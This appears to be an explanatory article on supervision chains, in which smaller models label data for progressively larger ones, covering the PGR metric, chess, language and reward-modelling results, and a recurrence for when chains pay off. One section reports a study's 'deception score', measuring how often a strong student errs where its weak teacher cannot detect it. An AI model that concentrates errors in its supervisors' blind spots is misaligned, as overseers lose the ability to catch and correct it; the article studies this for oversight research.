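# Bootstrapping supervision through chains of intermediate-sized models

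## What is a supervision chain, and what gap is it meant to close?

A supervision chain is a way of training a large machine-learning model with a signal that originally comes from a much smaller one. The small model labels data for a somewhat larger model, which then labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, study such chains because people may end up in the small model's position, responsible for training a system whose answers they cannot reliably check.

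### The supervision problem

Developers steer today's language models largely through human ratings. People compare a model's responses, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A rater cannot tell whether such a program follows the instructions or is safe to run, so the ratings will contain mistakes that nobody notices. The problem is still open. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree, according to Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*

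Studying this directly is hard because experimenters who cannot check the answers cannot score the experiment. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small model in place of the person as the weak supervisor, and a much larger model as the student. Both work on tasks with known answers, so the experimenters can measure how much performance the student loses because its supervision is weak.

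### Why a student can outdo its teacher

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it broad abilities that are not yet directed at a particular task. Finetuning then trains it more briefly on examples of one task, each with an answer attached. Ordinarily those answers are correct (the ground truth), but in the weak-to-strong setup they come from a smaller model and are usually called weak labels. Some weak labels are wrong, and because a small model tends to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of hard cases, its errors are easier to learn than random ones.

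In nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried, a student trained on a weak teacher's labels scored higher than the teacher. This happened even with naive finetuning, which means training on all the weak labels with no filtering and no change to the loss. A student trained this way could still learn the teacher's mistakes, and with unlimited data it should.

They explain this as elicitation. The larger model already learned most of what the task needs during pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use, and mostly correct labels can do that. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about the same project, gives the example of training a model to answer truthfully on questions people can check, in the hope that it will extend the concept to questions they can't.

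Two of the team's measurements fit this account. First, larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Second, the team tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the internal activations of a fixed model. On a set of language tasks, probes fitted with ground truth averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on ground truth. Probe accuracy rose to 78% when the team finetuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with ground truth, so training on flawed labels had made the correct concept easier to extract from the activations.

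Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the claim for small two-layer networks. Pretraining has given their strong model a subspace of dimension $s$ that contains the feature the task depends on, but not the feature's direction within that subspace. The strong model can learn the direction from the weak model's outputs, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of the dimension of the full input. Even with this guarantee, the strong model's error cannot fall below a level that depends partly on the weak model's error.

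Elicitation probably explains only part of weak-to-strong generalization. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks with random, unpretrained features, where a stronger model is a wider one. Under favourable assumptions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other possible explanations from earlier theory, including heavier regularization and stopping the student's training before it learns the teacher's errors. In a chain, intermediate models add nothing to the final student's pretraining, so if they help, they must do so by changing the labels.

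### Measuring the gap

The standard measure needs three scores on the same test: the teacher's, the student's after training on weak labels, and the score the same student reaches when it trains on ground truth. That last score is the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's gain over its teacher as a share of the gain that was available:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

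If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copies its teacher exactly, including its errors, gets 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels gets 1. The scores can be measures other than accuracy. EleutherAI, a research group, computes PGR from ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

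A chain has several teachers, and the PGR depends on which one goes into the formula. Suppose the first teacher scores 60, an intermediate model reaches 66, and the final student reaches 72 under a ceiling of 80. The PGR is 12/20, or 0.6, when measured against the first teacher, and 6/14, or about 0.43, when measured against the intermediate model. Only the first figure, which is higher than the 0.5 in the earlier example, is relevant to whether the chain was worth running.

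PGR also ignores where the student started, which can make weak supervision look much more effective than it is. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports scores averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks for the Qwen3 family of open models. The 0.6-billion-parameter teacher scored 52.6. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 86.0 after naive finetuning on the teacher's labels, with a ceiling of 87.0, which gives a PGR of 0.97. But the student scored 79.4 before any finetuning, so its PGR would have been 0.78 with no supervision. The paper's own measure, Recovery, starts from the student's score before finetuning instead of the teacher's score and gives 0.87.

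A high PGR on one pair of models may also fail to carry over to another. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment on small open models in which two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 and nine instances of Claude later reached 0.97. The highest-scoring method then produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

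### The procedure

Write the models in order of size as $M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots \to M_n$. Burns and colleagues took the general idea from older alignment writing and turned it into a training procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Finetune the smallest model, $M_1$, on examples with ground-truth answers.
2. Run $M_1$ on a fresh set of examples and keep its answers as weak labels.
3. Finetune $M_2$ on those examples and labels.
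4. Run $M_2$ on another fresh set, finetune $M_3$ on the result, and continue up to $M_n$.
5. Score $M_n$ on test examples that no earlier step has used.

Only labels pass from one link to the next. Each model starts from its own pretrained weights, and $M_3$ never sees what $M_1$ wrote.

Each step needs fresh data because a model can recall many answers from its own training set. If $M_1$ labelled the examples it had trained on, ground truth would leak into the next student's training labels, and the supervision would look better than it is. Later in the chain, reusing a dataset would pass on to $M_3$ the errors that $M_2$ had memorized from $M_1$. In the OpenAI chess experiments, where a model had to find the best move in a puzzle, $M_1$ trained on 50,000 puzzles, each later step used a new 50,000, and another 5,000 served as the test set. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical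 study of a single teacher and student, also gives the student a separate dataset.

The pure procedure uses ground truth once in training, at $M_1$, and twice in measurement, for the test scores and the strong ceiling. Actual experiments tend to use it more. Burns and colleagues checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The filter in *Trust Functions* needs labelled examples to learn which weak labels to keep.

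*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds chains with a different signal. The student writes the answers, and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word). Only the smallest model is rewarded directly using ground truth. But each later teacher is the best checkpoint from the stage before, and choosing it presumably requires a measure of accuracy, which a person supervising a system beyond their own ability would not have.

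### Neighbouring methods

Direct transfer, in which $M_1$ labels data for $M_n$ with no intermediate models, is the baseline that a chain has to beat.

Self-training resembles a chain in that it runs in rounds, but the model's size never changes. In each round, the model produces answers and trains on them, often after some selection. No round brings in a model with more knowledge from pretraining. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tests self-training on a task where a program can check the answers. It measures pass@K, the share of problems solved in at least one of K attempts. At large K, the self-trained model scored lower than the model it had started from. Self-training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but had not extended the range of problems it could solve. In a chain, each link introduces a larger pretrained model,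 which is a possible source of new ability.

Ordinary distillation runs the other way, from a large model to a smaller one. The student is meant to imitate the teacher closely because the teacher is usually right where the student is wrong. In a supervision chain the teacher is the weaker model, so a student that imitates it closely also copies its mistakes. The direction of transfer also affects results. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of teacher and student while holding training data fixed at 50 billion tokens for each. Larger teachers improved smaller students on every measure. Smaller teachers still improved larger students on downstream tasks and on unfamiliar text, but they made the 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on.

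Burns and colleagues call the chain "bootstrapping". The term can be confusing because research on noisy labels also uses it for mixing a model's own predictions into its training targets, which involves no second model.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A chain and a direct transfer are comparable only if they use the same first teacher and the same final student. Otherwise a gain might come from a better teacher or a larger student. Bao and colleagues start every chain from the same 0.5-billion-parameter expert and compare students of equal size. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) always uses the open model Mistral-7B as the final student and tests each weak teacher with and without an intermediate model.

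Even then the chain gets more training in total. Its chess version had two intermediate models, and by the team's description of the data the accounts look like this:

| | Direct transfer | Chain with two intermediate models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground-truth puzzles for the first teacher | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Weakly labelled puzzles, all steps | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Weakly labelled puzzles the final student sees | 50,000 | 50,000 |
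| Finetuning runs | 2 | 4 |

The final student trains on the same amount of data either way, which is the most important thing to match. A stricter test would also have the first teacher label all 150,000 puzzles for the final student, to see whether more labels would have had the same effect as the intermediate models.

The extra compute a chain needs depends on how its model sizes are spaced. If finetuning compute grows in proportion to model size, two intermediate models add about 11% to the compute for finetuning the final student when each model is ten times larger than the last. The longest chain Bao and colleagues ran used models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and by the same calculation its three intermediate models add about 82%.

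### Two rival expectations

A chain uses small steps between models in the hope that supervision transfers more easily across them. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that direct transfer recovered a good part of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, and very little when they were far apart. Several short steps succeeded in that setting where one long step failed. Each student needs a teacher only slightly weaker than itself, and the last teacher is far better than the model that began the chain.

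However, every step can also add error. The labels that $M_2$ writes contain mistakes learned from $M_1$ as well as its own, and $M_3$ has no ground truth to distinguish either kind from correct answers. Bao and colleagues warn that chained distillation may amplify the effects of a teacher's defects even while overall accuracy initially rises. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found both effects in a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini. The intermediate model gave some protection against lost accuracy, but training still left the final student too corrupted.

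## What have plain chains gained on chess and language tasks?

A plain chain uses naive finetuning at every step. Its one clear success is on chess puzzles, where it beat direct transfer by the widest margin for the largest students. On language tasks the gains have mostly been small or absent, and in one experiment the final student became much worse at answering questions correctly. The main tests date from 2023 and 2024. Chains from 2026 change the procedure. One on chess filters each teacher's labels, and in Bao and colleagues' chains the teacher scores the student's own answers.

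### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues used puzzles from the chess website lichess.org. Each puzzle has a position and the best moves from it, and the team scored only the first move. The model reads the game so far as a list of moves in standard notation and has to write the next one. In one easy puzzle, rated 695 on the Elo scale of chess strength, the answer is a queen capture with check. A harder one, rated 2253, comes after 41 moves by each side, and the answer is a queen move that captures nothing.

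The teachers and students were all base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning OpenAI had pretrained them but not yet turned them into assistants. The largest had used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Their pretraining data included records of chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. But those players may not always have played the best move, so the models could still learn from finetuning on puzzles.

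A weak label in this experiment is a single move. The team sampled from the teacher at temperature 0, which means always taking its most probable output. The student therefore gets no information about the teacher's confidence or its second most probable move. Accuracy is the share of the 5,000 test puzzles on which the model's move matches the correct one.

Direct transfer worked badly with the smallest teachers. PGR was close to zero, and far larger students ended up about as accurate as small ones. PGR was higher with larger teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. For any given teacher, though, PGR fell as the student grew, and Burns and colleagues thought that accuracy might also decline for the largest students.

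The chain replaced the single step with three, using two intermediate sizes. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had flattened under direct transfer. PGR also improved, most for the larger students. The chain was the best method the team tried for chess, and they used it for their headline comparison between a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4.

The size of the chain's gain is harder to determine because the paper reports accuracies and PGRs, including those of the intermediate models, only as points on graphs. The text describes the shape of the curves but doesn't quantify the improvement. Test-set noise is probably not a serious problem, since 5,000 puzzles give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for a model that solves half of them, though this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

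The training recipe may also have made direct transfer look worse than it had to. Each model went through its training puzzles five times, and the team did not stop any run early. In their reward-modelling experiments, students much larger than their teacher often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass over the data, because they had begun to fit the teacher's errors. The same happened on the language tasks, where stopping at the best point, which requires ground truth, raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training.

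If large chess students overfit in the same way, a shorter run might have narrowed the chain's lead. Overfitting is milder when the gap between teacher and student is small, so five passes would have hurt the chain less than direct supervision. The published chess results do not include a run that would settle this.

The chain's extra labels seem less likely to explain its success, because giving the largest student more labels from the smallest teacher would also give it more chances to learn that teacher's errors.

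Burns and colleagues also made a more important comparison by testing each model on the puzzles before any finetuning. Because the pretraining data included chess games, these scores were a strong baseline, and they rose with model size. Some students finetuned on labels from much weaker teachers scored below their own baseline, so the weak labels had made them worse at the puzzles.

So the chain may help on chess partly because its labels come from a better teacher and harm the student less. The paper also plots chains against the untrained models, but does not state in its text which chained students beat them. PGR can't show this either, because it measures progress from the teacher's score.

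### Language classification and reward modelling

The same team tried chains in two other settings. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. The team converted each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. The second was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train an assistant. The data were the human comparisons that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT's reward models.

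| | Chess puzzles | Language classification | Reward modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model produces | A move, written out | Yes or no | A preference between two responses |
| Weak label | The teacher's most probable move | The teacher's probabilities | The teacher's probability |
| PGR with direct transfer | Near 0 for the smallest teachers, up to above 0.4 for small gaps | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
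| PGR as the gap widens | Falls | Rises or stays level | Rises or stays level |
| Effect of the chain | Clear gain, largest for big students | Small gain | No gain |

The evidence for the last row is weaker for language and reward modelling than for chess, because Burns and colleagues describe their chain experiments in those two settings as preliminary and report the outcome in one sentence, without scores.

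The team thinks the difference comes from how PGR changes with the size of the gap. On chess, PGR falls as the gap widens, which favours several narrow steps. In the other two settings, PGR was no lower across a wide gap than across a narrow one, so the intermediate models had little to improve. The team calls this explanation an intuition, and three settings would hardly support a stronger claim.

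The form of the answer may also contribute. A student that rejects a wrong label on a yes-or-no question is right, but a chess position usually offers dozens of legal moves, so a student that rejects its teacher's bad move can easily play another bad one. Larger students agreed with their teachers less often on chess, as on the language tasks, yet with the smallest teachers their accuracy stayed flat, so much of the extra disagreement must have brought no gain in accuracy. The form of the answer can't be the full explanation, because reward modelling is also a choice between two answers and direct transfer did poorly there.

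For language classification, Burns and colleagues also tried an alternative to the chain that needed no intermediate models or extra finetuning runs. They added an auxiliary confidence loss, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For small gaps between teacher and student, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning.

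Chaining did not improve reward modelling, although the student evidently had room to improve. When the team first finetuned the student on the text of the responses, ignoring which ones people had preferred, and then trained it on weak labels, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024) make a much stronger claim for chains in *Explanation, Debate, Align*. They compare three methods with naive finetuning and report the lowest p-values for the chain, 0.003 for accuracy and 0.002 for PGR. They also report that agreement between student and teacher fell from 0.88 for small models to 0.75 for large ones under the chain, but only from 0.90 to 0.87 under naive finetuning. They take the larger drop as evidence that the chain helps a student surpass its supervisor.

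These numbers are hard to give any weight. The p-values come from paired t-tests, but the paper does not state what the pairs were, how many there were, or how many training runs they came from. In a table of results with one component removed at a time, accuracy is 0.80 and PGR is 0.55 without the chain. The table has no row for the complete system, so readers can't work out how much the chain added. According to the caption, the other two components are the most important, although the scores are lowest when the chain is missing.

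The experimental design raises further doubts:

- The paper describes GPT-4-family models spanning seven orders of magnitude of compute, reached through OpenAI's public interface, with the output layer of each replaced by a classifier. Outside users do not get that kind of access to the weights. The researchers on *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* had to give up on the confidence loss for this reason.
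- The methods section names two settings, language tasks and chess. The results cover a third, ChatGPT reward modelling, for which OpenAI used proprietary data.
- Several of the main findings match those of Burns and colleagues almost exactly, including the rise in PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the confidence loss.
- The pseudocode does not describe a chain. Both intermediate models train on the first teacher's labels, and the better of the two then teaches the final student.

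Even taken at face value, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama's paper reports promising results on chess and limited results elsewhere, the same pattern OpenAI had already published. The paper should not count as an independent replication.

### Harmlessness, and errors the first teacher cannot catch

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but the mistakes a supervisor can't detect are the most concerning. *Super(ficial)-alignment* examines whether a student's errors are concentrated where its teacher has the least knowledge, and whether an intermediate model changes that.

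The setup gives the student two goals that pull against each other. A weak model teaches it to prefer harmless responses, while separate data with correct labels teach it to prefer helpful ones. Training for helpfulness costs the student some accuracy on harmlessness. The team then looks at where those losses fall, using four models for each test example:

1. A student trained on the weak harmlessness labels alone, which gets the example right.
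2. A student trained on the same labels plus the helpfulness data, which gets it wrong. An example that meets both conditions is a loss.
3. A copy of the teacher trained on ground truth.
4. A copy of the student trained on ground truth.

The teacher or the student "knows" an example if its ground-truth copy gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.75.

The deception score is the share of losses that fall on examples the student knows and the teacher does not:

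$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{losses on examples known to the student but not to the teacher}}{\text{all losses}}$$

If helpfulness training causes 200 losses and 60 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.3. In the team's reward-modelling tests with direct transfer, scores were around 0.2 or higher and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest teacher. Scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened, so the team tried a chain.

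In the chains leading to Mistral-7B, the earlier models came from two older families, GPT-2 and OPT. For each first teacher, the team tried every available model between it and Mistral-7B as the single intermediate model. All the models learned through SimPO, which uses pairs of responses to train a model to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

The chain alternated between two sets of 4,000 examples. The first teacher trained on the first set with ground truth and labelled the second. The intermediate model trained on those labels, then labelled the first set for Mistral-7B. Reusing the first set should not leak its correct answers, because the intermediate model had never trained on them. Only the last step used the helpfulness data.

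With an intermediate model, Mistral-7B was more accurate on harmlessness and had a consistently lower deception score. These results appear only as graphs, and each comes from a single run because the experiments needed a lot of compute. The team describes the chain's benefit as limited.

The accuracy gain started from a low baseline because direct transfer often failed outright in this preference setting. With the two smallest GPT-2 models as teachers, students did not even match their teachers. Better teachers helped, but not reliably. An intermediate model can look useful here just because direct transfer works so poorly.

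The lower deception score is more interesting, because the team always calculated it with the first teacher's knowledge. If they had switched to the intermediate model's knowledge, the score could have dropped merely because that model knows more, leaving fewer examples in the "unknown to the teacher" group. The drop therefore reflects a real shift in the student's losses towards examples that the first teacher knew or that the student itself did not. The team suggests that the intermediate model knows some of what the first teacher doesn't, which makes it harder for the student to deceive its supervisor on those examples.

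A simpler explanation, which doesn't require deception, is that the first teacher's labels are least reliable on examples it does not know. A student that learns from them is only weakly confident in the right answers, so a competing goal can easily change them. The paper's case study is consistent with this. On a question about stealing electricity, Mistral-7B gave the harmless response a probability of only 0.53 before the helpfulness data and 0.30 after. An intermediate model that supplies better labels on such examples would lower the score by making the student more confident in its correct answers.

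When the team trained students only on examples that the teacher had labelled correctly and with high confidence, the deception score did not reliably fall, which suggests that wrong labels are not the only cause. But these students still had no supervision on examples outside the teacher's knowledge, which the chain does label, so their answers to those examples could have been just as fragile.

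The score is also a proportion, so it can fall if other losses increase, even when the number of undetectable errors stays the same. Anyone using a chain as a safety measure would also need to know that number.

### Learning a style without the mistakes

The chain in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* had a worse outcome. The paper uses the task of answering general questions in the voice of a pirate, chosen because it makes what the teacher has to offer easy to separate from what it gets wrong. The student can learn the voice from the teacher, but it already answers the questions better than the teacher does, so it has nothing to gain on content.

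Four small open models, instructed to talk like pirates, wrote the training answers. Some answers were wrong. For example, when asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on each small model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini then trained on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither GPT model was instructed to talk like a pirate, so any pirate speech in its answers had to come from the training data.

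The test questions came from reduced versions of two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, with 100 questions each. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 10 for content and again for style, and the researchers averaged ten such ratings. The table gives the scores of GPT-4o-mini at the end of each chain. The last three rows, which average over the four teachers, compare the chain with two other methods.

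| First teacher or method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 5.29 | 8.47 | 7.03 | 8.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.12 | 7.87 | 4.59 | 7.30 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.88 | 4.49 | 3.19 | 3.66 |
| Chain, average | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Refinement, average | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
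| Doubled data, average | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Refinement is the researchers' own method. They show the strong model a few of the weak teacher's answers as examples, have it answer the remaining questions, and then finetune it on what it wrote. The strong model copies the style of the examples but supplies its own facts. Their substitute for the confidence loss is doubled data, which trains the strong model on two answers to every question, one from the teacher and one of its own.

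On TruthfulQA, the chain and refinement transferred the pirate voice equally well on average, but the chain's content score was about half as high. On AlpacaEval, the chain did better on style but lost three points on content. Doubling the data preserved the content but mostly failed to transfer the voice.

The researchers report that the chain offered some protection compared with direct transfer, but they show the scores for direct transfer only in graphs. The intermediate model was a poor safeguard because training on the weaker model's answers had already degraded it. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo had trained on Falcon's answers and was asked for words that rhyme with "instruct". It greeted the user in pirate talk and announced the task, but offered no rhymes. Before finetuning, it had handled the same question without trouble. In the Falcon chain, a model trained this way writes the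 labels for GPT-4o-mini.

The size of the first teacher did not predict the result. Gemma, the smallest of the four first teachers, led to the best content scores and close to the best style scores. What later models in a chain learn seems to depend on the quality of the first teacher's answers, which parameter count predicts only roughly. It is also unclear whether the intermediate model is intermediate in size, because the two OpenAI models are ordered by ability rather than by published parameter counts.

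With 100 questions per benchmark and one model as the judge, small differences in the table mean little. A gap of three or more points on a ten-point scale is more meaningful, and it appears on both benchmarks.

The researchers argue that weak supervision succeeds only if the student ends up better than it was without it. The pirate chain fails this test on content, and the chess chain has not clearly passed it.

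The two experiments also differ in how much the student needs its teacher. A base model has to learn that it should give the best move, and correct weak labels help with that. An assistant such as GPT-4o-mini is already trained to answer questions correctly, so a wrong answer in its training data can only make it worse. A chain seems more promising for the base model, although nobody has run both kinds of task with the same models.

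### Relabelling without a larger model

Each link in a chain adds a new set of labels and a larger pretrained model to learn from them. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) comes close to separating the effects of the two. It tested models of 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters on eight datasets covering mathematics, planning, logical inference, science questions and several kinds of commonsense reasoning.

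The first results support part of the case for chains. Each model taught the next size up, and in every pairing the student's average score was higher than its teacher's. For a given student, a larger teacher also gave better results. But every teacher had trained on human labels, so these were separate direct transfers. In a chain, the 4-billion-parameter model would have learned from the 1.8-billion-parameter model's labels, which would presumably have made its own labels worse.

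They then tested whether a student could keep improving by teaching itself. The trained student relabelled its training data, and a second model of the same size trained on the new labels. The second model got fewer examples right than the first. The graphs show the same result for all three pairings of model sizes, from 0.5 billion parameters with 1.8 billion up to 4 billion with 7 billion.

The student corrected more of its teacher's answers than it made wrong, so its labels were more accurate than the teacher's. Surprisingly, a model trained on the student's labels still did worse than one trained on the teacher's. Mixing the two sets of labels gave better results than using the student's alone, but no better than using the teacher's.

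Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety. A model's own labels mostly match the answers it would already give, so training on them makes it more confident and its answers less varied without adding much new information. A smaller model's labels are less accurate but include more that the model being trained would not have produced.

If this is right, it is moderately encouraging for chains, where the labels always come from a different model. But models from one family, pretrained on similar data, might make similar enough predictions for some of the same narrowing to occur between neighbouring sizes. The accuracy of an intermediate model's labels would also be an imperfect guide to their usefulness.

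Part of the decline may come from reusing the same questions. The student relabelled the questions it had trained on, so it could have been repeating some of its teacher's errors from memory. Its new labels would then have been better on average but not independent of the old ones. The OpenAI chess chain avoided this by using new puzzles at every step. Repeating the self-training experiment with new questions would show how much of the decline comes from reusing the data and how much from the lack of a larger model.

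## When should several small steps beat one large step?

A chain beats direct transfer when its short steps together close more of the gap than one long step does. PGR measurements from single steps give a rough prediction of when this happens. The calculation below is an illustration based on the definition of PGR, not a published law. It fits the chess result but predicts a small gain on reward modelling, where chains gained nothing.

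### From one step to several

Let $s_i$ be the score that model $i$ reaches in the chain, $c_i$ its strong ceiling, and $p_i$ the PGR of the step that trains it. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives

$$s_i = s_{i-1} + p_i\,(c_i - s_{i-1})$$

Each student starts from its teacher's score and closes a fraction $p_i$ of the gap to its own ceiling. The first model trains on ground truth, so its score $s_1$ equals its ceiling $c_1$.

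Suppose four models have ceilings of 30, 45, 60 and 75. If every step has a PGR of 0.5, the second model reaches 37.5, halfway from 30 to 45. The third then reaches 48.75, halfway from 37.5 to 60, and the fourth reaches 61.875, halfway from 48.75 to 75.

| | Ceiling | Score with PGR 0.5 | Score with PGR 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First teacher | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second model | 45 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
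| Third model | 60 | 48.75 | 34.35 |
| Final student, chain | 75 | 61.9 | 38.4 |
| Final student, direct transfer | 75 | 52.5 | 34.5 |

With a PGR of 0.5 per step, the chain gains 31.9 of the 45 points between the first teacher and the final ceiling, so its end-to-end PGR is 0.71. Direct transfer does better only if its PGR across the same gap exceeds 0.71. With a PGR of 0.1 per step, the chain's end-to-end PGR, and therefore the threshold for direct transfer, falls to 0.19.

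In this calculation, a poor step lowers the final score without ruining the chain. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the best number of steps for a procedure in which every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities of success.

On chess, Burns and colleagues found PGRs above 0.4 for some short steps and near zero for the longest ones. With the ceilings in the example, three steps with a PGR of 0.4 each would bring the final student to 57.4, while direct transfer would leave it little better than its teacher. The real chess ceilings were different, but such a large difference in PGR favours a chain under almost any spacing of the ceilings.

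### Why equal PGRs still favour the chain

The last row of the table assumes that one long step recovers the same share of its gap as each short step. The chain still comes out ahead, because its final student learns from a better teacher. When every step has the same PGR, $p$, the chain's lead over direct transfer is

$$(1-p)\,(s_{n-1} - s_1)$$

where $s_{n-1}$ is the score of the last teacher. With a PGR of 0.5, the last teacher is 18.75 points better than the first, and half of that advantage reaches the final student. With a PGR of 0.1, the last teacher is only 4.35 points better, but nine-tenths of the advantage carries over, a lead of 3.9 points.

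The lead disappears when the PGR is 0 or 1. In this example, it peaks at about 9.5 points when the PGR is near 0.45.

### The mismatch with reward modelling

The recurrence predicts some gain from chains even when PGR does not depend on the size of the gap. At a PGR of 0.1, roughly what Burns and colleagues measured on reward modelling, the predicted gain is about 9% of the distance from the first teacher to the final ceiling. They suggest that chains did little for reward modelling because PGR was no lower across wide gaps than across narrow ones, but this alone does not explain the result.

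PGR may have risen somewhat as the gap widened. If short steps recover 0.1 and the long step recovers 0.19, the chain has no advantage, and both figures are within the range the team reported.

A gain this small could also be hard to distinguish from noise. If the distance from the first teacher to the final ceiling were 10 points instead of 45, the chain's predicted lead would be 0.9 points. The difference between two models' scores on 5,000 test examples has a standard error of up to about 1 point, not counting variation between training runs. The reward-modelling chains were preliminary experiments, so the team could easily have missed an effect of this size.

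Noise also makes it hard to measure the PGR of a short step. A 1-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.02 when the gap is 45 points, but by 0.07 when it is 15 points, which is a large error if the true value is 0.1. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) warns that PGR can become arbitrarily large when the floor and ceiling scores are close. It therefore averages the scores before calculating the ratio, which would be sensible for chains too.

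### Does a teacher's score determine how well it teaches?

The most doubtful part of the recurrence is its assumption that an intermediate model trained on weak labels teaches as well as a model trained on ground truth. Burns and colleagues measured the PGRs it uses with teachers trained on ground truth, but only the first teacher in a chain is trained that way. Later teachers inherit errors from their weak labels, and these errors may be easier for the next student to learn.

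The gap that a student faces in a chain has two parts:

$$c_i - s_{i-1} = (c_i - c_{i-1}) + (c_{i-1} - s_{i-1})$$

The first part is the difference between the two models' ceilings. The second is the teacher's shortfall, which is how far its weak training left it below its ceiling. The single-step experiments used teachers trained on ground truth, which have no shortfall, so those experiments don't measure how much of a shortfall a student can recover.

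Suppose a student recovers none of it. The recurrence then becomes

$$s_i = s_{i-1} + p_i\,(c_i - c_{i-1})$$

With a PGR of 0.5 per step, the scores in the example are now 30, 37.5, 45 and 52.5. Direct transfer at the same PGR also reaches 52.5, and the two final scores are equal for any constant PGR and any number of steps. Under this assumption, Burns and colleagues are right that a chain helps only if short steps have a higher PGR than long ones. Short steps did have a higher PGR on chess, so the chain would still win. Three steps at 0.4 would bring the final student to 48, compared with barely more than 30 for direct transfer.

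Real chains could fall between the predictions of the two versions of the recurrence, or below both. In Zhou and colleagues' relabelling experiment, the extra link added no size. The first version predicts a gain in this case, because the student is still below its ceiling, and the second predicts no change. The result was a decline, perhaps partly because the questions were reused.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that teachers with equal scores teach equally well. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies linear students that minimize squared error. Such a student inherits the part of its teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. No measurement of the teachers' accuracy would have predicted that the student in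 the second case would be worse than its teachers. The proofs do not cover finetuning whole language models, which is not linear.

Some evidence from ordinary distillation is more favourable to the first version. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) trained copies of one image classifier for 5, 10, 15 and 100 passes over the data and used each copy to teach the same smaller network. The more accurate copies were better teachers. But all of them had learned from correct labels, so their errors came from too little training rather than from a weaker model.

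A direct test for supervision chains would compare two teachers with the same size and score, one trained on weak labels and the other on a small amount of ground truth. If the same student learned less from the first teacher, that would mean the recurrence overestimates what chains can do.

### Choosing the intermediate sizes

The recurrence does not include parameter counts. The choice of intermediate models affects the result through their ceilings and the PGR of each step, and the two versions of the formula imply different choices.

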